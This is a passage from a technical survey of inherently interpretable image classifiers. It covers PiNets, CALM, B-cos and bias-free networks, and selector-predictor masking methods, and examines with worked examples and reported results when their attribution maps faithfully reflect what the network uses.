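PiNets make the map as detailed as the image. Lobet and Chiaromonte (2026), in *Aligned explanations in neural networks*, argue that a network should build its prediction from its explanation, a property they call explanatory alignment. This requires that the network itself produce the attributions, that a simple operation turn them directly into the prediction, and that they apply to features people can interpret, such as pixels.

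A PiNet has an encoder, which extracts features from the image x, and a decoder, which turns them into one coefficient πᵢ(x) for each pixel. The network then multiplies the coefficients by the pixel values, a step called the "second look", and adds up the products:

$$\hat y = a + b\sum_i \pi_i(x)\, x_i$$

For a given image this looks like a linear model, but the coefficients themselves depend on the image. With a = 0 and b = 1, the effect of a small change to pixel i is

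$$\frac{\partial \hat y}{\partial x_i} = \pi_i(x) + \sum_j x_j\,\frac{\partial \pi_j(x)}{\partial x_i}$$

The map shows πᵢ but omits the sum that follows it, which is the pixel's influence on the coefficients of all pixels. A pixel with a coefficient of zero can therefore still determine the score. Lobet and Chiaromonte acknowledge that the coefficients need not highlight what they depend on.

One of their own experiments demonstrates this. They trained PiNets on ToyShapes, a set of artificial images of squares, circles and triangles, to detect whether an image contains a triangle. One version, with a naive decoder (a simple layer with no suitable spatial structure), classified accurately, but its maps located the triangles hardly better than chance. The encoder had apparently already recognised the triangle, so the decoder only had to spread the result over some set of pixels with the right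 sum, which is enough to satisfy explanatory alignment.

Lobet and Chiaromonte therefore use alignment as only one of four criteria, abbreviated as MARS:

| Criterion | Meaning | How they assess it |
|---|---|---|
| Meaningful | The map marks the relevant signal | Share of the triangle marked, times share of the background left out |
| Aligned | The map directly produces the prediction | Follows from the design |
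| Robust | The map does not depend heavily on context | Change in accuracy when the network classifies the image multiplied by its map |
| Sufficient | The marked signal is enough to recover the prediction | The same change in accuracy |

The first criterion measures agreement with annotations, so a map that marked only the corner a network uses to recognise a triangle would get a low score. The test for robustness and sufficiency comes closer to measuring consistency, but a drop in accuracy does not show whether robustness or sufficiency has failed.

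PiNets located the triangles much better with a decoder that gradually enlarges the feature maps. Their maps were better than Grad-CAM's when no cut-off was applied. When the researchers used the best cut-off for each method, PiNets needed extra training techniques to match Grad-CAM. One technique penalises the network if its map changes when the input image is multiplied by that map, and another averages ten PiNets. Both made accuracy much more stable when the network classified images filtered in this way. Adding 25 correct maps to the training data made the maps almost perfect. PiNets took about twice as long to train as the ordinary networks.

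More precise labels also helped. Lobet and Chiaromonte trained a PiNet and a segmentation network with the same encoder and decoder on satellite images of floods. The PiNet was given only the number of flooded pixels in each image, while the segmentation network was given a label for every pixel. The overlap with the hand-drawn flood maps was 0.256 for the PiNet and 0.332 for the segmentation network. A total area constrains the map more than a yes-or-no label does, but a network could still get the total right while putting the water in the wrong place.

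A good decoder makes the map more likely to follow the image but doesn't guarantee that it will. BagNet's guarantee comes from its receptive fields, which stay the same however the network is trained.

### Changing the pixels outside the highlighted region

Research on prototype networks tests locality directly. These networks compare each location in the last grid with learned examples of object parts, such as the head of a blue jay, and compute the class score as a weighted sum of the best matches. To show where a match is, researchers usually enlarge the grid of similarities to the size of the image and draw a box around the highest values.

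Carmichael, Lohit and colleagues (2023) point out in *Pixel-Grounded Prototypical Part Networks* that in most of these networks, every location in the last grid depends on every pixel. Among the networks in the original work, a VGG19 had the smallest average receptive field, at about 70% of the image, yet the box typically marks the top 5% of the map. They also note that a layer that transposes the grid would destroy the match between map and image positions, as the swapped entries do in the example with two halves.

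Sacha, Jura and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Benchmark for Evaluating Spatial Misalignment of Prototypical Parts Explanations*, measure the problem by using an optimiser to make small changes only to pixels outside the box, in order to weaken the match inside it. They record how far the box moves, how much the best similarity falls, and how much accuracy the network loses. In one example, the similarity fell by 75% although the pixels in the box were untouched. The match therefore depends on pixels outside the box, but the size of the drop does not show how much those pixels contributed to the original match, because the optimiser looks for the most damaging changes.

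The two groups propose different remedies. Carmichael and colleagues limit the receptive fields and draw each match at its actual receptive field, which gives a guarantee similar to BagNet's. Sacha and colleagues keep the architecture and add a training penalty for changes in the similarities when everything outside the highlighted region is hidden. The penalty can be applied to existing designs, but it only discourages dependence on distant pixels and does not rule it out.

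### A constant that changes the map

Additivity also has a problem when a softmax follows the class scores. Kim, Choe and colleagues (2021) observe in *Keep CALM and Improve Visual Feature Attribution* that adding the same constant to every class score changes the CAM map but leaves every probability unchanged. Suppose the map for a class has the values 3, 1, −1 and −3 at four locations. CAM usually sets negative values to zero and divides by the maximum, which gives 1, 0.33, 0 and 0. Adding 2 to every value for every class gives 1, 0.6, 0.2 and 0, so a location that looked irrelevant now seems to matter.

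Scaling the map between its minimum and its maximum removes this effect, as Kim and colleagues note. But the added amount can also differ between locations. If we add 8 to the values of all classes at the last location only, every class score rises by 2 and the probabilities still do not change. The map becomes 3, 1, −1 and 5, so the location that had the lowest value now has the highest, under either kind of scaling. Gairola and colleagues made this kind of change by adding the same vector to the weights of every class, and found that LRP localised very differently.

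One reply is that the map explains the class score, which did change. Another is to subtract one class's map from another's before any scaling, which cancels whatever was added to both. The average of the difference is the logarithm of the ratio of the two classes' probabilities. This difference explains why the network prefers one class to the other, but not why it gives a class a high probability. BagNet has the same problem because it ends in a softmax. FA-CNN does not end in a softmax, so adding a constant to its class values would change its output.

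Kim and colleagues' remedy, class activation latent mapping (CALM), is to build the map out of probabilities. The network has two branches. One gives each location z a probability p(z | x) of being the place of the cue, the evidence by which the network recognises the class. The other gives the probabilities of the classes at that location, p(y | x, z). Their product is the map, and its sum is the class probability:

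$$p(y \mid x) = \sum_z p(y \mid x, z)\; p(z \mid x)$$

For example, suppose two locations have probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 of holding the cue, and the class "dog" has probabilities of 0.9 and 0.5 there. Multiplying the two probabilities at each location gives map values of 0.72 and 0.10, which sum to the network's probability for "dog", 0.82. Adding a constant to all class scores at one location no longer affects the map, because the constant cancels in the softmax at that location.

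The training data do not include the cue's location, so Kim and colleagues tried two ways of training without it. CALM-ML directly maximises the probability of the correct class. CALM-EM uses the network's current estimate of the cue's location as a training target for each location.

The researchers tested the maps on 191 pairs of bird species that differ in at most three body parts, such as the head and the wings. The difference between the two species' maps should pick out those parts. Average precision was 34.3% for CALM-EM, 29.6% for CAM and 27.3% for CALM-ML, so the probabilistic design alone did not improve precision. CALM-EM's accuracy also fell faster than the other methods' when the researchers blurred the highest-ranked pixels, though the gap was smaller on ImageNet. This comparison involves different classifiers as well as different maps, and a classifier that relies on a small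 cue will lose accuracy quickly once that cue is gone.

The cost was lower accuracy in most cases:

| Dataset | Ordinary ResNet50 | CALM-EM | CALM-ML |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUB (birds) | 70.6% | 71.8% | 59.6% |
| OpenImages | 72.1% | 70.1% | 70.9% |
| ImageNet | 74.5% | 70.4% | 70.6% |

Kim and colleagues attribute the loss to CALM's simpler final step. An ordinary network combines the evidence from all locations before the softmax, whereas CALM forms class probabilities at each location and then averages them, so its earlier layers have to do more of the processing.

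CALM is additive but not local. Its locations are cells in a 28×28 grid of ResNet50 features, and each cell's receptive field extends far beyond the pixels beneath it. Kim and colleagues argue that a map entry is positive only if it contributes to the class probability. This is true of the cells, but a pixel can influence the probability through a cell elsewhere in the grid.

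## Bias-free and B-cos networks

PiNets need a decoder to give each pixel a coefficient, but an ordinary ReLU network already has such coefficients, which Satkiewicz and colleagues call the pullback. They are the gradient, so gradient times input accounts for the whole class score except for a constant that comes from the layers' biases.

In a unit with a bias, such as ReLU(x − 1), gradient times input can differ from the output. At x = 3, the output is 2 and the gradient is 1, so gradient times input gives 3, which is 1 too high, the size of the bias. Integrated Gradients with a baseline of zero gives the correct 2, because the gradient is 0 until x reaches 1 and 1 afterwards. Without the bias, the unit is ReLU(x), and the output and both attributions are 3.

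The biases that an attribution map leaves out can decide which class a network chooses. *B-cos Alignment for Inherently Interpretable CNNs and Vision Transformers* (Böhle, Singh and colleagues, 2023) compares the two highest class scores in small networks trained on CIFAR-10. In networks with batch normalisation, the biases made up most of the difference between the two scores, so a map without them would omit most of the reason for the network's choice.

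### Removing the biases

Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2021), in *Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks*, prove that gradient times input and Integrated Gradients agree in any ReLU network without biases. The argument follows what happens when every pixel value is multiplied by the same positive number α:

1. Every weighted sum in the first layer also grows by the factor α, because no constant is added to it.
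2. ReLU and pooling preserve the factor. For example, max(0, αz) = α max(0, z), and the largest value in a block stays the largest.
3. The same holds in every later layer, so f(αx) = αf(x), and the score of an all-zero image is 0.
4. No ReLU switches on or off, so the gradient at αx is the same as at x.

Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline averages the gradient over exactly these scaled images. The average is therefore the gradient itself:

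$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = x_i\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f(\alpha x)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha = x_i\,\frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_i}$$

Integrated Gradients satisfies completeness, so gradient times input now does too, and it needs only one gradient computation. Such a network cannot compute either of the earlier two-pixel functions, min(1, x₁ + x₂) and max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1), because doubling both pixels must double its score.

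Hesse and colleagues trained three networks on ImageNet with and without biases. The gap in the table is the average relative difference between gradient times input and Integrated Gradients.

| Network | Top-5 accuracy with biases | Top-5 accuracy without | Gap with biases | Gap without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 79.21% | 78.54% | 79.0% | 1.2% |
| VGG16 | 90.44% | 90.25% | 97.8% | 0.4% |
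| ResNet-50 | 92.56% | 91.12% | 93.8% | 0.0% |

The small gaps that remain come from approximating the integral numerically.

The loss of accuracy is sometimes larger. When Böhle and colleagues trained standard networks without biases, top-1 accuracy fell from 77.4% to 70.1% for a ResNet-101, but only from 70.4% to 69.6% for a VGG-11. Grabska-Barwińska (2020), in *Measuring and improving the quality of visual explanations*, set the biases of more than 20 trained ImageNet networks to zero without retraining. This ruined the performance of most networks with batch normalisation but hardly affected most of those without it. After fine-tuning, a VGG-16 recovered its full performance and a ResNet-50 recovered more than 99% of it.

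A bias-free network also cannot use contrast to tell classes apart, since halving the contrast halves every class score. This can be an advantage. When Hesse and colleagues lowered the contrast of the test images, an ordinary AlexNet lost much of its accuracy and the bias-free one lost none. The zero baseline is a more serious limit. Just as a black baseline gives too little credit to pixels that are nearly black, a zero baseline usually gives too little to pixels of roughly average colour, because networks usually receive images with the average colour subtracted.

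Completeness did not make the maps much better. Grabska-Barwińska tested maps by removing pixels until the predicted class changed, using maps made for other images as a baseline. Removing the biases from the ResNet-50 made its signed maps more accurate but did not improve the network's best maps. Grabska-Barwińska concludes that completeness is not essential for interpretability. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) shows that, for smooth models, any method that satisfies completeness and two other common requirements equals gradient times input plus a remainder. Such a method may therefore share the weaknesses of gradient times input, such as a tendency to trace edges.

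### Weights that have to match the input

The next step was to change how the weights come about. Böhle, Fritz and Schiele (2021), in *Convolutional Dynamic Alignment Networks for Interpretable Classifications*, replaced fixed filters with filters that the network computes afresh for each patch. In these CoDA-Nets, a unit with the input patch x computes

$$w(x) = g(ABx + b), \qquad \text{output} = w(x)\cdot x$$

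A, B and b are learned, and g rescales the weight vector so that its length is at most 1. The output therefore cannot exceed the length of the input x, and it approaches that length only if the weights point in nearly the same direction as x. Training for high class scores pushes the weights towards patterns typical of the class. The bias b affects the weights, but the output is still a sum of weights times inputs, so the contributions of the inputs still add up to the whole output.

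A CoDA-Net reached 93.8% accuracy on CIFAR-10, about the same as a ResNet-56. But training was so slow that Böhle and colleagues had results for only 100 of the ImageNet classes, where accuracy was 76.5%.

Böhle, Fritz and Schiele (2022), in *B-cos Networks*, got a similar effect from fixed filters. An ordinary unit without a bias computes w·x, which is the length of w times the length of x times the cosine of the angle between them. A B-cos unit scales its weights to length 1, written ŵ, and multiplies the result by a further power of the cosine:

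$$\text{B-cos}(x; w) = (\hat w\cdot x)\;|\cos(x,\hat w)|^{B-1}$$

With B = 1, a B-cos unit computes an ordinary weighted sum. With B = 2 and an input of length 1, the response falls from 0.5 to 0.25 at a cosine of 0.5, and from 0.1 to 0.01 at a cosine of 0.1. It doesn't change if the input aligns perfectly with the weights. Raising B to 2 makes the unit non-linear, so the network can work without ReLUs.

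Böhle and colleagues train B-cos networks with binary cross-entropy, the loss that Gairola and colleagues found to give better localised maps. This loss directly rewards a high score for the correct class. The length of each unit's input limits its output, so the network can reach high scores only by aligning its units' weights with their inputs.

### One matrix per image

For a given image, the cosine in each unit is just a number. Each layer therefore multiplies its input by a matrix, whose rows are the unit's weights scaled by that number. Multiplying the matrices of all L layers gives a single matrix for the image:

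$$f(x) = \tilde W_L(a_L)\cdots \tilde W_2(a_2)\,\tilde W_1(x)\,x = W(x)\,x$$

Here aⱼ is the input to layer j, and each row of W(x) corresponds to one class. Multiplying a row elementwise by the image gives the attribution map for that class, and the map's values add up to the class score.

For example, if a unit has weights (1, 0), B = 2 and input (3, 4), the cosine between its weights and input is 3/5 = 0.6. The unit's output is 3 × 0.6 = 1.8, its row of W(x) is (0.6, 0), and the two inputs contribute 1.8 and 0.

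Black pixels would normally have the value 0 and could never contribute. B-cos networks therefore store each pixel as six numbers, r, g, b, 1 − r, 1 − g and 1 − b, so that black and white pixels have the same total. The six numbers also allow a row of W(x) to be displayed as a colour picture, which often resembles the object. Unlike the pictures from guided backpropagation, the rows of W(x) depend on the class. For one photograph, a B-cos network gave "container ship" and "rapeseed" probabilities of about 50% each, and subtracting one map from the other separated the evidence for the two classes.

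A ReLU network without biases also has a matrix W(x) for each image. *B-cos GNNs* (2026), which applies the B-cos design to networks that process graphs, notes that a ReLU network's weights are generally not aligned with the input. Both designs therefore give an exact breakdown, and B-cos adds alignment.

### Accuracy and localisation

The 2022 networks had no normalisation layers and lost up to 1.9 percentage points on ImageNet, while a B-cos VGG-11 gained 0.6. Training and inference took up to 60% longer. The 2023 work brought back normalisation without its biases. Its localisation scores come from the Grid Pointing Game with nine photographs per grid, where a uniform map scores 11%. All figures are percentages:

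| Network | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, B-cos | Localisation, B-cos map | Integrated Gradients on the B-cos network | Integrated Gradients on the ordinary network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-11 | 70.4 | 69.0 | 85.6 | 59.2 | 21.1 |
| ResNet-50 | 76.1 | 75.9 | 90.2 | 57.5 | 26.9 |
| ResNet-101 | 77.4 | 76.3 | 91.8 | 57.9 | 27.4 |
| DenseNet-121 | 74.4 | 73.6 | 92.1 | 50.9 | 23.0 |
| ResNeXt-50 | 77.6 | 75.6 | 91.2 | 63.0 | 27.1 |

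The B-cos ResNet-101 also has no biases, but it lost only 1.1 points, compared with 7.3 for the ordinary network without biases. The loss was larger, at 5.0 points, for ConvNeXt-Tiny, a more recent design.

Integrated Gradients is also complete, so completeness does not explain why the B-cos maps localise so much better on the same network. As in the earlier grid tests, small contributions from other cells may be correct even though they lower the score. Localisation improved further when Böhle and colleagues counted only about the strongest 2.5% of pixels.

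B controls a trade-off between accuracy and localisation. On CIFAR-10, raising B from 1.25 to 2.5 improved localisation but lowered accuracy from 93.8% to 92.4%.

### Image borders as a substitute for biases

Some B-cos networks learned to reproduce the effect of a constant bias term. In a ResNet-18, the maps for every class put most of their positive credit on the image borders, which are present in every photograph. The borders raised the scores of all classes, and the network then used the object's features to lower the scores of the wrong ones.

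The maps correctly showed that the borders contributed to the score, but they were of little help to users. Subtracting the average map over all classes removed the borders and left the object. Böhle and colleagues preferred to change the training by raising the target probability for each wrong class from 0 to 1 divided by the number of classes. The network then no longer had to find strong evidence against hundreds of classes, and the maps highlighted the object.

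Wolf, Kavak and colleagues (2025) met a similar problem in *SIC*, which uses a B-cos network to compare an image with typical training images of each class. In early experiments, the network used negative contributions from the corners of the image to scale down its similarity scores. Retraining with a different scaling of the scores helped.

### Converting a trained network

Training large networks from scratch takes a lot of compute, so *B-cosification* (Arya, Rao and colleagues, 2024) converts networks that are already trained. The method starts by halving the first layer's weights and copying them with the opposite sign to the three extra colour channels, which gives the same sums on normalised images. It keeps the ReLUs and leaves the weights at their original lengths. The result is a B-cos network with B = 1 and biases, and its output is unchanged. The method then sets B to 2 and the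 biases to zero, and fine-tunes the network to recover its accuracy.

The maps of an ordinary ResNet-18 had a localisation score of 21.4%. After fine-tuning, the score was 47.2% if the network kept its biases and 87.6% if they were removed, with almost the same accuracy. Across 12 networks, converted versions were on average 2.5 points more accurate than B-cos networks trained from scratch, and reached the same accuracy about five times faster.

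Conversion can still lower accuracy. The accuracy of one ResNet-50 rose from 76.1% to 76.5%, but that of a better-trained one fell from 80.9% to 77.3%. The map also explains the converted network, whose weights have changed, rather than the original.

Arya and colleagues also converted the image-text model CLIP. Maps for its actual output were diffuse. The maps became much sharper when the researchers gave more weight to the locations that best matched the text, but CLIP does not use this weighted score to compare an image with a text.

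Researchers have since built B-cos versions of language models (*B-cos LM*, 2025) and image generators (*Interpretable Diffusion Models with B-cos Networks*, 2025). Results on medical images are less clear than those on photograph grids. In *Faithful, Interpretable Chest X-ray Diagnosis with Artifact-free B-cos Networks* (2025), the B-cos maps on one dataset had an average overlap of 1.6% with the annotated regions, compared with 15.6% for Grad-CAM on an ordinary network. A variant designed to remove artefacts from the maps reached 4.6%. Coarse maps that fill a region tend to score higher on overlap. The variant scored slightly higher than Grad-CAM (16.2% compared with 14.1%) on a measure based on how much of the attribution falls in the right place, though neither measure tests consistency.

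### Exact sums and the effect of removing a region

Dividing any class score among the pixels in proportion to their squared brightness would also give contributions that sum exactly to the score, but would reveal nothing about the classifier. The B-cos breakdown is better founded because W(x) is the product of the matrices that the network applies to the image, although those matrices themselves depend on the image.

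Suppose a program removes a region from the image x, leaving x′. The class score then changes by

$$f(x) - f(x') = W(x)\,(x - x') + \big[W(x) - W(x')\big]\,x'$$

If removal sets the region to zero, the first term is the sum of the map's values in that region. The map omits the second term, which is the effect of the new weights on the remaining pixels. PiNets have the same limitation, but BagNet avoids it for distant patches.

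The unit with the weights (1, 0) and the input (3, 4) shows how large the second term can be:

| | First pixel | Second pixel |
|---|---|---|
| B-cos contribution | 1.8 | 0 |
| Gradient times input | 2.95 | −1.15 |
| Drop in output when the pixel is set to 0 | 1.8 | −1.2 |

The B-cos map gives the second pixel a contribution of 0, but removing that pixel raises the output from 1.8 to 3 because the input then points in the same direction as the weights. The map correctly predicts the effect of removing the first pixel. The ordinary gradient roughly predicts the effect of removing the second pixel but overestimates the effect of removing the first.

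Both rows of attributions add up to 1.8. A B-cos unit's output also grows in proportion to its input, so the proof for bias-free networks applies and gradient times input is complete. The two maps differ because the gradient includes each pixel's effect on the cosine, while the B-cos map treats the cosine as a constant and in that sense restricts the backward signal too.

Bias-free ReLU networks have the same problem wherever removing a pixel switches a ReLU on or off. For example, a network without biases can compute min(x₁, x₂) for positive inputs as x₁ − ReLU(x₁ − x₂). At (3, 2), the score is 2. Gradient times input and Integrated Gradients from zero both attribute 0 to the first pixel and 2 to the second, even though setting either pixel to 0 lowers the score to 0.

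Wolf and colleagues call an explanation faithful if it meets the requirements that Sundararajan and colleagues proposed, including completeness, and they prove that B-cos maps do. These requirements do not cover removing one region from an image. Wolf and colleagues also note that a B-cos network computes a new weight matrix for each input, so a single map does not describe the network's general behaviour.

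The colour encoding also complicates deletion tests. No colour sets all six of a pixel's numbers to zero, since r and 1 − r cannot both be 0. Painting the pixel black sets three of them to 1, so it can still contribute to the score. The results of a deletion test with black pixels would therefore not match the map's values exactly, even if W(x) stayed the same.

In a full network, the difference between the map's values and the effects of removing parts of the image has to be measured. The proof by Ancona and colleagues rules out an exact match in non-linear networks, so *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain* (2022) removes random sets of pixels or image segments and measures how well their summed attributions correlate with the change in the score. This test would suit B-cos networks, whose 2022 and 2023 evaluations relied on the Grid Pointing Game.

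Böhle and colleagues tested the attribution maps of CoDA-Nets by removing pixels. Removing the lowest-ranked pixels first had little effect on the class score, and the maps also did well when the highest-ranked pixels were removed first. This is good evidence that the maps rank pixels correctly, but it does not test whether they correctly show how much the score would fall without those pixels.

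## Networks that classify only the selected pixels

A selector-predictor network discards most of the image before it classifies, whereas a B-cos network uses every pixel and then divides the class score among the pixels. The selector is a neural network that takes the whole image and produces a mask marking the pixels to keep. The predictor is a second network that classifies the image with all the other pixels blanked out. The mask serves as the attribution map, and producing it takes only one pass through the selector.

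Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), in *Have We Learned to Explain?*, describe the objective behind two early designs, L2X ("learning to explain") and INVASE. Both train the selector and the predictor together to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\log q(y \mid m(x,s)) - \lambda R(s)\big]$$

Here s is the mask, m(x, s) is the masked image, and q is the probability the predictor assigns to the correct class y. R(s) grows with the number of pixels kept, and λ sets how heavily each one is penalized. INVASE uses this penalty, while L2X fixes the number of pixels in advance.

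The map seems bound to be consistent with what the predictor uses, because the predictor receives only the kept pixels. Baumhauer, Slijepcevic and Zeppelzauer (2021) make this argument in *Bounded logit attention* for a network that keeps or drops whole cells of a feature map. They consider a built-in mask accurate by construction, but a post-hoc map always open to question. Unlike a trained network with an information bottleneck, a selector-predictor network has no unrestricted version that could have used other features.

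### Passing the class through the mask

Suppose a selector receives photographs of dogs and cats, all with blank corners. For every dog, it keeps only the top-left corner pixel, and for every cat, only the top-right one. The predictor learns that a visible top-left corner means "dog". If the selector recognises the animals perfectly, the predictor will be perfectly accurate too, but the map will mark only a blank pixel that carries no evidence about the animal.

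The argument for consistency doesn't account for the mask. The predictor gets the positions of the kept pixels as well as their values, and the selector chose those positions after processing the whole image, so every pixel can affect the class score through the selector and the mask. Jethani and colleagues call this "encoding".

The training objective provably favours signalling the class through the positions of the kept pixels. If the image fully determines the class and has at least as many pixels as there are classes, the best solution under a penalty on kept pixels never keeps more than one. An image from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, has 784 pixels, so the position of one kept pixel could signal any of 784 classes, and MNIST has only ten.

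Zhmoginov, Fischer and Sandler (2019), in *Information-Bottleneck Approach to Salient Region Discovery*, had already produced such a code. Their images contained a digit from 0 to 4 and four solid rectangles. The masks kept rectangles and often left out the digit entirely, yet the predictor's accuracy was about 99%. When the researchers uncovered another random patch of each image, accuracy fell to about 33% for some digits, even though the predictor received more of the image.

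To test L2X and INVASE, Jethani and colleagues trained a separate classifier, EVAL-X, on images with each pixel removed at random with probability one half. These masks are unrelated to the class, so EVAL-X has to learn from the pixel values. The researchers then gave EVAL-X the pixels each selector had kept. The images were chest X-rays, roughly half showing an enlarged heart and half a normal one.

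| Method | MNIST, own predictor | MNIST, EVAL-X | X-rays, own predictor | X-rays, EVAL-X |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L2X | 96.0% | 11.4% | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| INVASE | 93.1% | 50.3% | 74.3% | 52.3% |
| REAL-X | 93.8% | 86.7% | 75.0% | 70.3% |
| Classifier with all pixels | 97.8% | – | 78.0% | – |

L2X kept one pixel per digit. Its own predictor classified 96.0% of the digits correctly from that pixel, while EVAL-X did little better than guessing.

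Some of the gap may come from EVAL-X. Its training masks keep about half of the 784 pixels, so it was trained on almost no images with only one. This hardly matters for L2X, because the brightness of one pixel cannot identify a digit 96% of the time. The result for INVASE is less clear. Jethani and colleagues note that INVASE kept much the same pixels for every digit, and a mask that is the same for every digit cannot encode which digit the image shows.

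### Training the predictor on random masks

Jethani and colleagues propose a remedy, REAL-X, whose predictor is trained only on random masks, like EVAL-X. The selector then learns to keep the few pixels from which this predictor gives the correct class a high probability. Because the predictor never trains on the selector's masks, the two cannot learn to encode the class in the positions of the kept pixels. On MNIST, REAL-X kept pixels along the strokes of the digits, and EVAL-X recognised 86.7% of the digits from them.

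Zhmoginov and colleagues suggest two other remedies. One is to add a random patch to every mask during training, which makes a code based on position unreliable. With this change, their masks concentrated on the digits, and average accuracy stayed above 93% for every digit when they added random patches during testing. The other is to give the selector a small receptive field, so that it cannot recognise the whole object and has less to encode.

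Training a predictor on random masks can greatly reduce its accuracy. Zhang, Lee and Wang (2024), in *Comprehensive Attribution*, trained several designs from scratch on ImageNet-9, which has nine classes. REAL-X reached 66.1% accuracy, compared with 91.2% for an ordinary ResNet18. They attribute the loss to the difference between the random masks used to train the predictor and the masks the selector later gives it.

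### A formal definition of encoding

Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024), in *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*, define encoding as a difference between two probabilities. Let e(x) be the set of pixels that the selector keeps for image x. Suppose that it keeps the set v and that these pixels have the values a. The mask encodes if, for some set of cases with a probability above zero,

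$$q(y \mid x_v = a,\; e(x) = v) \;\neq\; q(y \mid x_v = a)$$

The right side is the probability of class y given only the values of those pixels. The left side is also conditioned on the selector having chosen them. Suppose half of the photographs show dogs, and a blank top-left corner leaves the probability of "dog" at 0.5. If the selector keeps that corner only for dogs, knowing that it was kept raises the probability to 1, so the mask encodes. A selector that keeps the same pixels for every image cannot encode, because its choice gives no information about the image.

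The definition also covers a subtler case, in which the kept pixels are relevant but the mask hides the pixels that make them relevant. Puli and colleagues built images with four patches, two showing colours and two showing animals. If the top-left patch is blue, the top-right animal determines the label, and if it is red, the bottom-right animal does. Suppose a mask keeps only the animal that determines the label. If colours and animals are equally common and independent, an image with a dog at the top right has the label "dog" with probability 0.75. If we also know that the selector kept this patch, the probability is 1, because the choice reveals that the top-left patch is blue. A user would conclude that the colour doesn't matter, although changing it can change the class.

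Jethani and colleagues proved that joint training favours leaving out inputs that decide which other inputs matter. In three artificial datasets where the sign of one number decides this, L2X kept that number in 24 to 62% of cases, INVASE in 38 to 47%, and REAL-X in all of them.

Puli and colleagues used the patch images to compare three ways of scoring masks. In remove-and-retrain (ROAR), a good mask leaves nothing useful for the retrained classifier. The EVAL-X score is the average log-probability of the correct label given the values of the kept pixels. STRIPE-X, their own score, subtracts a penalty from the EVAL-X score. The penalty is 20 times an estimate of how much the selector's choice reveals about the label beyond those values. Higher is better in every column:

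| What the mask keeps | Encodes? | ROAR | EVAL-X | STRIPE-X |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The colour and the animal that counts | No | 0.69 | −0.34 | −0.38 |
| Always the bottom-right patch | No | 0.59 | −0.61 | −0.61 |
| Only the animal that counts | Yes | 0.69 | −0.41 | −0.87 |
| The one patch that best supports the predicted label | Yes | 0.69 | −0.41 | −1.30 |
| A patch whose position signals the label | Yes | 0.51 | −0.69 | −5.95 |

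ROAR gives two encoding masks the same score as the best honest one. Once the animal that the label depends on is removed, the rest of the image is useless for predicting the label, so leaving the colour out of the mask does not change the score. EVAL-X ranks the best honest mask first, and Puli and colleagues proved that a mask with the highest possible EVAL-X score never encodes. But EVAL-X also ranks two encoding masks above the honest mask that always keeps the same patch. Only STRIPE-X ranks both honest masks above all the encoding ones. It relies on learned probability estimates, so poor estimates can produce a wrong ranking.

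The guarantee for EVAL-X no longer helps when a size limit rules out the best mask. Puli and colleagues allowed REAL-X to keep only one of the four patches, and for every image it kept the one with the animal that determines the label. Random training masks prevent the predictor from learning a code, but the selector's output can still depend on a colour that the mask hides.

These scores concern the labels in the data. To explain a particular network instead, Puli and colleagues would replace the labels with that network's predictions.

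### Evidence missing from the mask

A mask can also leave out evidence without encoding anything. The training objective rewards a small set of pixels that is sufficient for the class, so if a dog's head is enough, it does not reward keeping the body.

Zhang and colleagues try to correct this with COMET, which adds a third network, the detector. They train it on complete images and then freeze it. During the selector's training, the detector tries to classify the part of the image that the selector has removed. With x_s for the kept part and x_{1−s} for the removed part, the selector minimises

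$$\mathcal{L}_P(x_s) \;-\; a\,\mathcal{L}_D(x_{1-s}) \;+\; b\,\max(\bar s - t,\, 0)$$

The first term is the predictor's loss, which is low when the predictor classifies the kept part correctly. The second rewards the selector when the detector fails on the removed part. The third penalises masks whose average value, $\bar s$, exceeds $t$, which Zhang and colleagues set to 0.1.

The detector also addresses a problem called interlocking. If an untrained selector happens to keep background, the predictor learns to classify backgrounds, and training then reinforces the selector's choice. In a test on ImageNet-9, a predictor trained on objects had a loss of 0.0027 on objects, one trained on backgrounds had a loss of 0.0080 on backgrounds, and each had a loss of about 0.03 on the other's input. Once both networks rely on backgrounds, changing only one of them therefore increases the loss. The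 frozen detector still recognises the object in the removed part of the image, which pushes the selector towards keeping the object.

COMET reached 94.3% accuracy on ImageNet-9, about three percentage points more than the ResNet18. On artificial pictures of plants, where the colour of either the flower or the stem determines the class, its masks covered the deciding part better than other methods' maps did. Its overlap score was 72.5, compared with 39.2 for a B-cos network.

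Zhang and colleagues tested consistency by removing the pixels with the highest mask values and classifying the rest with COMET's predictor. Removing 5% of the pixels lowered accuracy on ImageNet-9 to 10.6%, while an ordinary ResNet18 stayed at 85.2% when the pixels were selected with Grad-CAM. The two classifiers differ, however, and COMET's predictor has learned to work with a small part of the image. Removing 20% lowered its accuracy to 2.1%, far below the 11% expected from guessing, so a lack of evidence alone cannot explain the result.

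COMET discourages the corner-pixel code, since the detector would recognise the dog in the removed part. But it trains the selector and the predictor together, so the outline of a larger mask could still signal the class. COMET could also leave out the colour in the patch images. A mask that keeps only the animal that counts meets both of COMET's requirements, because the kept part and its position determine the label and the removed part does not predict it. The selector can also keep too much, because it has to keep whatever the detector can recognise, including evidence that the predictor may ignore.

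### Masks on feature maps

Alshami, Agnihotri and colleagues, in *AIM* (2025), build the masks into an ordinary convolutional network and apply them to its feature maps. They expect a network that has to choose a few locations to prefer features that remain reliable when the background changes. AIM needs only class labels for training and works as follows:

1. The image passes through the usual stages of the network, each of which produces a coarser grid of features.
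2. At each of the last two or three stages, a small network decides for every location whether to keep it (1) or drop it (0).
3. AIM multiplies the processed features by this mask, which sets dropped locations to zero.
4. It enlarges the coarsest masked grid, adds it to the next finer one, and repeats this until it reaches the finest stage in use.
5. A final layer classifies the sum.

Each stage also has its own classifier, whose errors train that stage's mask. An optional term, (r − τ)², penalises a mask if the share r of locations it keeps differs from a target τ. Training starts with τ at 100% and gradually lowers it to 35% or 25% so that the network can adapt.

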